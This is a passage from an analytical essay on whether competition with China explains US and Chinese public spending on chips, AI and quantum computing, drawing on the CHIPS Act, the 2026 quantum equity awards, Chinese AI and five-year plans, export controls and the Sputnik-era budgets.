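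The shortage is a better explanation of why Congress approved the money, but the terms of the subsidies fit a fear of China more closely. In January 2022 the Commerce Department reported that buyers' typical stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. But carmakers mostly lacked older, cheaper chips, and Congress reserved only $2 billion of the $39 billion in factory subsidies for those. Much of the rest went to advanced chips, which American companies bought mainly from Taiwan, an island that China claims and might attack. Congress also barred subsidised companies from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years.

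Jobs mattered too. Intel announced a $20 billion factory site in Ohio in January 2022, then postponed the groundbreaking ceremony that June because Congress had not yet funded the subsidies. The law requires applicants to make commitments to workers and local communities, which suggests legislators wanted more than a fast supply of secure chips.

The Senate passed its version of the bill by 68 to 32 in June 2021, and the House passed a different one the following February with a single Republican vote. In June 2022 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, threatened to block a compromise unless Democrats dropped an unrelated plan on climate, taxes and drug prices, even though he regarded domestic chip production as a matter of national security. Schumer stripped the bill down, and it passed the Senate by 64 to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour, including McConnell.

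Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so the Democrats could not have passed this one alone. Many Republicans disliked giving billions of dollars to profitable companies, and security against China gave them a reason to accept it. This makes the act the best American example of the approval claim. The rivalry claim could still be right, since the argument could only persuade senators who were worried about China or whose voters were. Schumer and Young may have had several motives, but the votes they needed probably depended on the rivalry.

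The rivalry may also have influenced how officials later used the money. Between August 2025 and July 2026 the Commerce Department added nine projects to the factory programme, according to GAO. Seven are for mining, refining metals or making magnets, not for chips themselves. China dominates the world's supply of rare-earth magnets and restricted exports of them in 2025. The timing is consistent with a response to those restrictions, though GAO says only that the department gave most weight to economic and national security. Some of the $39 billion moved towards a weakness that China had just exploited, but the total stayed the same, so budget totals would not show this kind of reaction.

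### The quantum awards of 2026

The third decision, which needed no vote, came on 21 May 2026, when the Commerce Department signed nine letters of intent, worth $2.013 billion, to fund quantum computing. The sums below come from the department's official notice, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026). A letter of intent is a plan, not yet a contract. The department signed final awards with five of the nine companies on 8 September.

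| Company | Main purpose | Planned in May ($ million) | Final award, 8 September ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Factory for superconducting quantum chips | 1,000 | – |
| GlobalFoundries | Factory for several kinds of quantum chip | 375 | up to 375 |
| Atom Computing | Computers using neutral atoms | 100 | – |
| D-Wave | Superconducting computers | 100 | up to 100 |
| Infleqtion | Computers using neutral atoms | 100 | – |
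| PsiQuantum | Computers using light | 100 | up to 100 |
| Quantinuum | Computers using trapped ions | 100 | up to 100 |
| Rigetti | Superconducting computers | up to 100 | up to 100 |
| Diraq | Computers using electron spins in silicon | up to 38 | – |
| Total | | 2,013 | up to 775 |

The final awards came to 39 percent of the May total, based on the figures in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026). IBM accounts for most of the rest. It plans to match the government's $1 billion and build the factory in Albany, New York, through a new company called Anderon, according to *IBM and U.S. Department of Commerce Announce Proposed $1 Billion CHIPS Award* (The Quantum Insider, 2026).

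In May the department wrote of "the race to develop utility scale, fault-tolerant quantum computers", meaning machines that are useful in practice and can correct their own errors. It mentioned national security several times but never named China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised "thousands of high-paying American jobs". The race could as easily be between companies, since the department was explaining why it had chosen firms with different designs. Officials may leave out a rival's name for diplomatic reasons, so they may still have had China in mind, but the word "race" in this announcement is poor evidence that they did.

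### Money that Congress had provided for chips

The awards draw on the $11 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act provided in 2022 for microelectronics research, so they did not add to what Congress had given the department. Under President Biden, the department had committed $7.4 billion of this to Natcast, a non-profit that was to run a national semiconductor research centre. In August 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the agreement, arguing that the department had set up Natcast illegally. GAO puts the total value of cancelled research awards at $7.8 billion.

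A month later the department invited new proposals, particularly in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, among other fields. It warned applicants that it might want shares in return. The invitation came nine months before Trump's quantum orders of June 2026, which Kelley (2026), in *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*, described as long-awaited. So the orders cannot have started the programme, although the same officials may have been working on both.

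Competition with China could justify funding either quantum computers or the chip research that the department cancelled. GAO estimated that the department had lost at least two years of planning time by changing its plan, and warned that the delay could mean "ceding U.S. leadership of technological advances to competitor nations". Someone who knew only that officials feared China could not have predicted which of the two they would fund. Explaining the choice therefore requires another factor besides rivalry, such as the administration's preference for investing directly in companies.

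Officials used the same method in several fields, including quantum computing, which is good evidence of that preference. Optics & Photonics News' *US Commerce Department Announces US$2 Billion in CHIPS Quantum Awards* (2026) compares the quantum stakes with two from 2025, when the government converted Intel's chip grants into shares and the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. The Commerce Department also used the research fund to invest $500 million in SandboxAQ, which will use AI to look for new chip-making materials, and $400 million in two other companies.

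Lofgren called the quantum awards illegal the day after the announcement. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Calls Out Trump Admin* (Office of Zoe Lofgren, 2026), she said that Congress had provided the money for semiconductor research, did not want the government to use it to take shares, and had funded manufacturing separately. She also alleged a conflict of interest, because an Energy Department official who had reportedly helped choose the recipients used to work for IBM. GAO did not rule on whether the awards were legal, but found that the department had not explained how they fitted the four research programmes the law describes.

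The two parties agreed on the aim of American quantum leadership but fought over who should control the money. Lofgren did not dispute the need to invest, and she was not simply defending local interests. At a hearing in May 2025, she welcomed PsiQuantum as a leading company based near her district (Lofgren, 2025, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on Quantum Technology Leadership*), but a year later she attacked a programme that promised the company $100 million.

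### Shares first, cash later

Every award required the company to give the department a non-controlling minority stake. Rigetti (2026) said in a May securities filing that its $100 million would arrive over three years and that the government would receive shares for the full amount. D-Wave (2026) said it would issue $100 million in shares once the final documents were signed. The government's stake in GlobalFoundries, a much larger company, would be only about 1 percent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *US issues $2B+ in grants to IBM, others for quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

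*CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026) reports from the September filings that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum gave the government shares worth their full awards at signing, but about half the cash depends on meeting milestones. The government has received $300 million in shares from the three companies, and roughly $150 million of its payments to them still depends on technical progress. D-Wave had also warned investors in May that payment depended on "the availability of appropriated funds" (NNWire, *D-Wave Quantum Inc. and Department of Commerce Sign Letter of Intent*, 2026). Rigetti still listed the amount and timing of the money among its risks when it announced its final award.

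On these terms, the headline figure of $2 billion overstates both what the government has paid and what it has given up. Unlike a research grant, shares can be sold, and the Treasury could make a profit if these companies succeed. The department said the stakes would improve the taxpayer's return. The programme is therefore weaker evidence of alarm about China than a grant programme of the same size, because officials could have thought it a good investment. But shares in young quantum companies are risky, so officials could also have thought it a bad investment and gone ahead for security reasons.

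The choice of recipients doesn't show whether competition with China motivated the awards. The seven computer companies use five kinds of qubit, which would be a sensible hedge for any investor unsure which design will work, whether or not it feared losing to China. The two factories would serve many designers, and Quantinuum (2026) plans to have GlobalFoundries make some of its components, so one award creates business for another recipient. That looks like ordinary industrial policy, an attempt to change which industries a country has. Some of the benefit may go abroad, since D-Wave told investors that the money would speed up work at its sites in Florida, Connecticut and British Columbia, Canada.

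The approval claim fits this case worst. The department asked Congress for no new money, so it did not need to win votes, and its talk of a race could at most have helped justify a decision it had already made. The label claim fits the public record reasonably well, since the administration was buying stakes in several industries and used similar language about leadership for many of them. The rivalry claim remains possible, because officials may have chosen those industries with China in mind, but researchers would need the department's internal comparisons of the applicants to establish that.

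### Congress after the awards

Legislators have continued to propose their own quantum programmes. In late July 2026 Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the National Quantum Readiness Act. It would direct the Pentagon to support quantum technologies and would write two parts of Trump's June order into law, according to Rounds's press release, republished by the local political blog South Dakota War College as *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Bolster National Security and Innovation through Quantum Technologies* (2026). Trump's order came first, so here Congress was following the president's lead, not pressing him to react to China.

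The proposed 68 percent increase in military quantum spending would be a clearer test, because it involves new money. The headline of Scott (2026), *Congress Moves To Boost Quantum Funding By 68%*, links the increase to "China's $10 Billion Push", the doubtful figure that probably began with the laboratory in Hefei. It also lists the stock symbols of four American companies, so the article was presumably written for investors. The headline shows how journalists explained the increase, but legislators may have had other reasons for proposing it.

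The next Congress may produce better evidence about the Commerce Department's motives. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lofgren is seeking to chair the House science committee. A chair can issue subpoenas, which the minority's senior member cannot, and could use them to find out whether officials discussed China when they chose the nine companies. House Science Committee Democrats' *Press Releases* (2026) report that the department had not produced "a single responsive document" to Lofgren's outstanding requests by October, and that in November she sent letters telling more than 30 agencies, companies and individuals to preserve their records. The letters cover the committee's investigations in general, and the summaries do not mention the quantum awards.

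## Chinese spending decisions traced step by step

China's leaders settle most technology policy in private, and the legislature approves what they put before it, so researchers have no close votes to show them which argument mattered. They have to work from published plans, the dates of funds and projects, and what advisers and scientists say afterwards. The approval claim also has to be about a different audience in China, where a minister has to win over the leadership rather than voters, and compete with other ministries for money.

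### The AI plan of July 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, provides an English version in *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council gave international competition as its first reason, writing that the major developed countries were all making AI a national strategy and that China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative". Its second reason was economic growth. Its third covered an ageing population, environmental limits, better public services and "social stability", for which it wanted systems that could warn of unrest. It also wanted AI to strengthen national defence.

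The order of the reasons does not show how much each one counted, and the specialists who translated the plan disagreed about its emphasis. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre says it would be wrong to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination. He thinks Chinese officials were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the rising cost of health care, city transport and badly behaved civil servants. The plan was "not a moonshot", because it had dozens of aims rather than a single goal, and the drafters had included some phrases only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. In the same brief, Elsa Kania puts more weight on competition between states and on "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing research between civilian laboratories and the armed forces.

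In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), written before he published his theory of diffusion, Jeffrey Ding was closer to Creemers. He called economic benefit "the primary, immediate driving force" and cited forecasts that China had more to gain from AI than any other economy. The plan's numerical targets support this view because they are for the AI industry's output: 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. By Ding's calculation, the first target required tenfold growth in three years. But the State Council also wanted China to be the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, a goal about rank that the pursuit of growth alone would not require.

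The Ministry of Science and Technology had its own reasons for wanting the plan. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argue in the same brief as Creemers that the ministry, which was losing influence, drove the plan and tied AI to almost every other science programme it ran. The plan placed a new AI office inside the ministry. An earlier plan had divided responsibility for AI among the ministry and three other agencies, and Ding notes that the new plan left out those three. But by the time the office opened, fifteen agencies had a role.

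In a one-party state, the approval claim would mean that officials who want a larger budget tell their superiors that foreign countries are pulling ahead. The scientists who stood to benefit were also close to the decision. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had proposed an "AI 2.0" programme, and an academician, Pan Yunhe, later headed the plan's advisory committee, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. At least 17 of the committee's 27 members belonged to the country's two main science academies. No published document shows whether the argument about competition was what persuaded the leadership.

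### AlphaGo and the American reports

In the popular account, two matches of Go, an ancient Chinese board game, prompted the plan. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. The authorities stopped Chinese media from covering Ke's match. According to CNAS (2017), two professors who advised the government told the New York Times that the matches had spurred politicians to invest in AI. Ding reports that the professors called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment".

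Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, used the same phrase on the Asia Society's website, but he was describing how entrepreneurs in the city's technology district felt, not officials. The claim about the government therefore depends heavily on two advisers, even though other writers have often repeated it. Some other evidence supports the claim. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, reached their 2016 peak just after the match with Lee Sedol. A month later, Chinese military researchers held a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions.

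A second claim is that Beijing copied Washington. The Obama administration published the first of three AI reports in October 2016, and some analysts saw similarities between these and the Chinese plan. The dates allow a hoop test of both claims:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" policy includes AI among its fields |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
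| October 2016 | The White House publishes its first AI report |
| February 2017 | China adds AI to its list of "megaprojects", which brings substantial funding |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues its national AI plan |

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to explain much. The State Council completed its plan about six weeks later, and AI had already become a megaproject in February. The American reports came too late to explain the three-year plan of May 2016. In that plan, which CSET translated as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, the agencies say that they are carrying out the 2015 policy and want "new momentum for economic development". Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 came early enough that it could help explain all the later decisions, although two months is a short time for four agencies to conceive and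 agree on the three-year plan.

AlphaGo and the American reports most likely made AI a higher priority for a government that was already interested in it. Ding thinks the Chinese drafters may have used American policy as a template, but warns that Western analysts tend to assume other governments see events as they do. A Chinese book on AI strategy from the same period, partly by researchers at the technology company Tencent, put the United States first but also discussed the European Union, Japan and Britain. The book called for China to go from "running after" to "setting the pace".

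Even a strong AlphaGo effect would be ambiguous evidence for the rivalry claim. The match showed that a foreign company was ahead, but it also showed that machine learning worked much better than most people had thought, which would make any government keener on it. In Richardson's equation, the first lesson acts through k, the reaction to a rival, and the second through g, the motives that don't depend on a rival. Military planning offers a clearer case of reaction. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which relied on new technology to preserve the US military advantage. The Chinese military responded by revising its modernisation plans to invest more in AI, though outsiders cannot tell how much more.

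Much of the civilian money was available before the 2017 plan. The Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy (2025) traces state venture funds to 2005 and counts an average of 238 new ones a year between 2013 and 2018. The plan directed these funds towards AI rather than creating a new source of finance. The funds could also reach inland provinces where private investors were scarce. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* notes that the big Chinese technology firms were investing heavily in AI well before the government set targets. The label claim is therefore partly right about the total, since Chinese officials would probably have put the money into some industry anyway, but the plan did affect which industry they chose.

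### Snowden and quantum communication

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how widely the agency intercepted foreign communications, including in China. Several accounts attribute China's interest in quantum communication to these disclosures. According to *China's Quantum Ambitions*, Xi Jinping discussed the technology with Chinese researchers twice in the next three months, and in July he met Pan Jianwei, the country's best-known quantum physicist. By June 2014 China had started building what the South China Morning Post, quoted in McKivergan's *How Edward Snowden's Leaks Benefited China*, called the world's longest quantum communications network.

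*Chinese scientists are at the forefront of the quantum revolution* (2019) reports that Pan, too, credited Snowden with motivating Chinese quantum research. Jamestown Foundation's *Quantum Leap (Part 1)* (2016) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua for the view that Snowden and Pan were the two people who had contributed most to China's progress. Pan knows the history better than almost anyone, but as a physicist seeking public money, he also had reason to present the research as a defence against American spying.

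The programme began before the leaks. By 2008, another Chinese physicist, Chen Zengbing, was arguing that quantum links suited confidential messages better than ordinary links did. The Chinese Academy of Sciences approved the Micius satellite, the best-known Chinese quantum project, in 2011, so Snowden's 2013 leaks cannot have prompted it. The Jamestown Foundation adds in its 2026 account of Chinese quantum policy that Pan and the University of Science and Technology of China built up the research cluster in Hefei well before Beijing formally endorsed it.

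The disclosures do not explain why the research began, but they plausibly explain why the leadership gave it more attention after 2013. It is harder to tell whether they changed spending much, because none of these accounts compares budgets before and after June 2013. A national network must also take time to design, so construction within a year suggests that engineers already had plans that needed approval.

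Beijing's response to Snowden also fits poorly with the idea of a race. Chinese leaders worried about America's ability to read their messages, not about American progress in quantum communication, in which Washington had shown much less interest. They would have had the same reason to build the network if no American had worked on the technology. The response supports the rivalry claim, but it is closer to a security dilemma than to an innovation race.

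The effect does not seem to have extended to quantum computers, which would help China read other countries' messages but not protect its own. CNAS's *Quantum Hegemony?* (2018) described extensive Chinese funding for quantum science as a whole. But in 2021, eight years after the leaks, Lu Chaoyang, one of China's leading experimenters, was still complaining about slow funding. In The Wire China's *The Quantum Panic* (2025), Lu guesses that Google alone might be investing more than all of China, and says that some Chinese scientists were not convinced by the national project. He warned that with any more delay "we'll definitely be left behind". American physicists had made much the same appeal to Congress in 2017. Lu should not have needed to make this appeal if Chinese leaders had been determined to win a race to build a quantum computer.

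### Whether American export controls changed Chinese spending

Export controls are a better test of the rivalry claim than speeches, because Washington chose their timing and they did direct harm. The United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts for about three months in 2018, restricted sales to Huawei from 2019, and in October 2022 limited exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China as a whole. If American pressure drives Chinese spending, that spending should have grown or changed after these dates.

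US export controls cannot explain why China wanted to be self-reliant, because China was funding its own chip industry before any of them. It adopted a national semiconductor policy in June 2014 and set up an investment fund that, by Ding's account, had raised more than $20 billion by early 2018. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to build an AI chip 20 times better than one of Nvidia's by 2021.

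US export controls may explain why China's government spent more. The first round of its chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014. The second, in October 2019, had capital of 204 billion yuan, and the third, in May 2024, had 344 billion. The increases were 47 percent and 69 percent, and the larger one followed the harsher controls. This pattern is consistent with the claim that rivalry drives spending, but three rounds are very few observations. The rounds also came about five years apart, so the government may have planned to raise more money at about these times whatever Washington did. The fund also pays out its capital over many years.

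The autumn of 2022 is especially hard to interpret. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the chip controls and showed that Chinese companies had fallen behind. China's economy was also in trouble, with growth of 3.1 percent in 2022, a property crisis, and youth unemployment that reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The Carnegie Endowment treats technological competition and the need for growth as joint causes of what Beijing did next, and no one has found a way to separate their effects.

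Much of Beijing's response did not involve spending. In April 2023 the internet regulator drafted rules that would have required AI companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data. After objections from scholars and lobbying by companies such as Baidu, the final rules in July were much milder. The US export controls also did less damage than Chinese officials feared, at least at first, because companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that it could still legally sell. But officials' fears in late 2022 matter more than the actual damage for explaining their decisions then.

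The preceding two years fit the rivalry claim poorly. From 2020 to late 2022, while Washington was tightening its restrictions on Huawei, Beijing was punishing its own technology companies. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi, although both worked on AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the leadership could do this because it thought China had largely caught up in AI and the economy was strong. In those years, Beijing cared more about control at home than about competing with the United States. A government with the opposite priorities would have been unlikely to weaken companies it needed.

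The effect of the controls is clearer in what the Chinese state buys. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the new Five-Year Plan, Charles Sun of Yale describes a proposed rule that would let domestic products compete for government contracts as if they were 20 percent cheaper. Local governments have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Steering buyers away from better foreign chips makes sense if Washington might cut off the supply, but officials who wanted only growth would have little reason to do it. China had favoured its own products for years, as in Made in China 2025, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy.

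American pressure can also discourage some spending. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, argues in the same collection that the controls have pushed Beijing to get more out of the chips it has. The plan calls for a national network that sends work to underused data centres, and for an end to unneeded local projects. It also encourages companies to move to shared cloud services, which by one Chinese estimate have a utilisation rate of about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. Counting only new data centres would miss this part of China's reaction.

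On 19 November 2026 a US rule extended the controls to the remote use of advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. Two weeks later, it is too early to see any effect on public spending. The first good evidence will be the central government's 2027 budget, which it would normally present in March. If the rivalry claim is right, Beijing should pay for more domestic chips and computing power to replace what companies can no longer rent. But private firms were paying for the foreign chips, and they could respond by spending more at home or training smaller models, in which case the public budget might hardly change.

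### AI Plus, the Five-Year Plan and competition between provinces

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, is the first that Chinese officials wrote after ChatGPT and the chip controls. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economic research centre, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He also found a call to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition" and a military metaphor about storming fortified positions. Triolo thinks the new plan focuses much more on security than the last one, which treated chips, AI and quantum technology as part of ordinary industrial upgrading.

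This is the language of rivalry, and it resembles the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Chorzempa, who makes the comparison, sees the state's role as the main difference. Washington mostly promised to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing promised to build computing networks, a national data market and a chip supply that does not depend on the United States. The two governments can therefore describe the contest in similar terms but differ greatly in how much public money they put into it.

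Much of the Chinese plan concerns using AI rather than inventing it. AI Plus, a 2024 initiative, is meant to bring AI into factories, hospitals, public services and science. It resembles the kind of policy that follows from Ding's theory of diffusion. In mid-2025, the Carnegie Endowment compared the initiative to a "policy meme", a slogan that let others raise money for a shared goal without specific instructions for each ministry. The central government issued more detailed guidance that summer.

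Provinces and cities have taken up the slogan for their own reasons. Liaoning, an old industrial province in the north-east, promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. In early 2025 local governments and state companies across the country, many of them deeply in debt, hurried to install DeepSeek's models. Local officials wanted to attract investment and show Beijing they were competent, and they had behaved the same way after the 2017 plan. Meanwhile, venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups was down by almost half from a year earlier.

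Competition between provinces helps explain why China builds so many similar projects. Schaefer describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or any demand. The Jamestown Foundation reports that at least 12 provinces also have their own quantum plans. Beijing has tried to stop provinces from spending some of this money, so the total spent on these projects could mislead a Western analyst who takes it as a measure of Beijing's determination to beat the United States.

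The main motives for Chinese spending would respond differently if relations with Washington improved. The last column is a prediction from each motive, since nobody has been able to observe such a change:

| Motive | Spending it explains best | If American pressure eased |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Chip funds, preference for Chinese hardware | Would probably fall, but not to zero, because it began before the controls |
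| Growth and an ageing population | AI Plus, automation, health care | Would continue |
| Military use | Command systems, secure communication | Would fall slowly, if at all |
| Competition between provinces | Data centres, industrial parks, local funds | Would continue until Beijing changed the incentives |

### The turn to state venture capital

The National Venture Guidance Fund of late 2025 and the rush of money into quantum start-ups in early 2026 are part of a wider shift toward venture finance, which the new Five-Year Plan encourages. Triolo lists risk-sharing arrangements for investors in future industries, centres where scientists can test whether an idea could become a product, and large demonstration programmes. Banks are also lending more. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and some major banks aimed to increase lending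 to innovative companies by about 30 percent.

A domestic problem explains much of this. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's CSET notes that state universities and institutes produce a larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, while companies know more about what customers want. China's leaders have worried for years that discoveries do not become products. The new plan therefore gives companies more say over national research projects and more freedom in how they spend public money. The problem is acute in quantum technology because the field developed in state laboratories. CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement* identifies government leadership and long-term planning as distinctive features of China's approach. These help with building laboratories, but less obviously with finding customers.

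American policy may also have raised Chinese public spending indirectly, by reducing private investment. New US Treasury rules have largely kept American investors away from sensitive Chinese technology, and many Chinese AI companies have struggled to raise money without them. This gives Beijing a stronger reason to replace the lost capital. The budget records would then look just like a response to market failure, even though rivalry had created the shortage of private money. Nobody has measured how much of the new state finance replaces lost American investment, and weak growth at home has also made Chinese investors cautious.

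The Commerce Department's 2026 stakes in quantum companies are similar, but it isn't clear that either government copied the other, since each had already bought shares in other industries. Both were dealing with young companies that needed capital and had little revenue, which may be enough to explain why both chose to buy shares.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that Americans have misread China's aims. He distinguishes competition over technology in general from a race to AGI, and says that China's strategy prioritizes long-term development. In The Wire China, he calls the story of an escalating US–China race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading". American companies are the ones investing hundreds of billions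 of dollars in pursuit of AGI.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer statement of this case. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. The stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West and do not match how Chinese officials describe AI. American companies benefit when Washington believes the story, because they can use it to obtain investment and looser rules. The race to AGI that does exist is mainly among American companies.

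The official Chinese record gives this argument considerable support. AI Plus is about using AI in the existing economy, and the prime minister's annual work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes an American obsession with AGI but several different contests in China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concluded in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and warned Washington against provoking China into such a race. That could change if China's leaders became convinced that America was about to gain a permanent advantage.

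Some prominent Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he hopes to build it. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the final goal. These statements are evidence against the claim that only American companies are in this race. They are weaker evidence about the Chinese government's goals, since company leaders also make such statements to attract staff and investors, and DeepSeek began with money from a hedge fund, not the state.

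The Five-Year Plan's one relevant clause encourages researchers to explore paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Triolo reads this as a reference to AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology who co-edited the DigiChina collection, prefers "general-purpose AI", and thinks the phrase suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine with a human-like mind. But Chinese researchers also use the term to translate AGI, so the wording cannot settle which reading is right. Costigan argues more convincingly that the goal is not a high priority, because it appears in the five-year plan but not in the plan for the current year, and officials asked only for exploration.

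The strongest reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that outsiders might not know if Beijing were funding a secret project to build AGI. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly handed over their passports because they have access to information that could count as state secrets. Officials screen investors who want to meet the company's managers and have told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures show that Beijing treats the technology as a security matter, but not that it is funding such a project, since a government would also protect a commercially valuable company from foreign recruiters.

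Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about AGI, rivalry with the United States could still explain Chinese spending. China subsidises its chip industry partly because it fears American restrictions, and that fear does not depend on anyone's plans for superintelligence. Chinese officials also wrote of "first-mover advantage" in the 2017 plan, before most American politicians had heard of AGI, but they hoped to lead an industry. A rapid state effort to build AGI would need an enormous concentration of chips, and the new Five-Year Plan proposes to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters. Beijing could use these clusters to train a system meant to surpass human abilities or to run ordinary AI services for factories and hospitals, and satellite pictures of the buildings would not show which.

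## Earlier rivalries and countries outside this one

Nobody can observe what the US government would have spent on AI and quantum computing if China had stayed poor, so the nearest substitute is to compare the current case with earlier rivalries and with other countries. Historians can read many of the private discussions behind earlier American scares about a foreign rival, but not yet those behind recent decisions. Many countries with no prospect of coming first also fund these technologies, and their budgets give some idea of what governments spend when they have no race to win.

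### Sputnik and the research budget

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The satellite was harmless, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Congress more than tripled the NSF's budget within a year, according to Mazuzan's *The National Science Foundation*, a short history by the agency's own historian. Federal research spending as a whole took longer to peak:

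| | Before Sputnik | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF budget | $40 million (fiscal 1958) | $134 million (fiscal 1959) | nearly $500 million (1968) |
| Federally funded research, share of GDP | 0.82% (1955) | 1.86% (1964) | 0.63% (2022) |
| Space research, share of all American research spending | 0.9% (1957) | 20.9% (1965) | 7.9% (1972) |

The GDP share for 1955 comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D, and ratio of R&D*, and the shares for 1964 and 2022 come from the centre's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025).

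Much of the growth began before Sputnik. By fiscal 1958, the NSF's funding had already grown elevenfold from its first real budget of $3.5 million in 1952. The federal government's share of all American research spending rose from 54 percent in 1953 to 63 percent in 1957, then peaked at 67 percent in 1964. In June 1957 the NSF recommended that the federal government help universities pay for research laboratories, and Mazuzan concludes that Sputnik sped up the government's move in that direction. *The Cold War, Technology and the American University* (Douglass, 1999) similarly argues that the launch greatly enlarged an existing pattern of federal support.

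This earlier growth doesn't rule out rivalry as a cause, because the Cold War was already about ten years old. Mazuzan writes that American scientists were comparing themselves anxiously with the Soviet Union before Sputnik. But the growth does count against the popular story that a single shock created American science funding. Space research fits that story better. Its share of American research spending had stayed at about 1 percent since at least 1953, and no earlier trend suggested that it would reach a fifth.

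### A president who thought the money unnecessary

*Eisenhower for Our Time*, a history published by Cornell University Press, describes how President Dwight Eisenhower came to raise a defence budget he already considered large enough. American spending on missiles had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. Photographs taken by U-2 spy planes showed no Soviet preparations to deploy long-range missiles, but Eisenhower could not publish them without exposing the flights.

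Meanwhile, an advisory panel called the Gaither Committee warned that the Soviets were ahead and recommended another $3 billion to $5 billion a year for defence. Its secret report leaked, and Democrats accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap". The defence budget rose by about $2 billion. Eisenhower had told his defence secretary and science adviser that he did not want to spend money in response to public pressure.

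Securitisation theory explains this increase better than Richardson's model. The Soviets had shown that they could build a powerful rocket, but the United States spent the extra money to counter a lead in deployed missiles that the Soviets did not have. The public may not have been the audience that mattered. *Eisenhower for Our Time* cites the historian Yanek Mieczkowski, who argues that most Americans did not panic. In his account, politicians and journalists created the crisis, and the defence industry and scientists joined in because they saw a chance of government grants. If he is right, a race argument can raise a budget without first winning over voters, so the weak polling evidence on AI does not settle whether the argument works in Washington.

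### How an education bill became a defence bill

Sputnik also provides unusually direct evidence for the approval claim. Supporters of federal education funding had been losing for years, largely because many legislators thought schools were a matter for the states. Douglass counts about 50 bills for student loans or scholarships in 1956 alone, all of which failed.

On the day Sputnik was launched, Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, sent a memo to its chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama. According to the Senate's account, reproduced by Srigyan (2021) in *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*, McClure reminded Hill that the Senate had passed education bills in each of the last three Congresses but that all had died in the House. He suggested calling the next one a defence bill. Hill and the House sponsor, Carl Elliott, named it the National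 Defense Education Act (U.S. Capitol Visitor Center), and it became law in 1958. It funded student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. By 1960 federal aid to higher education was almost 14 times its 1958 level.

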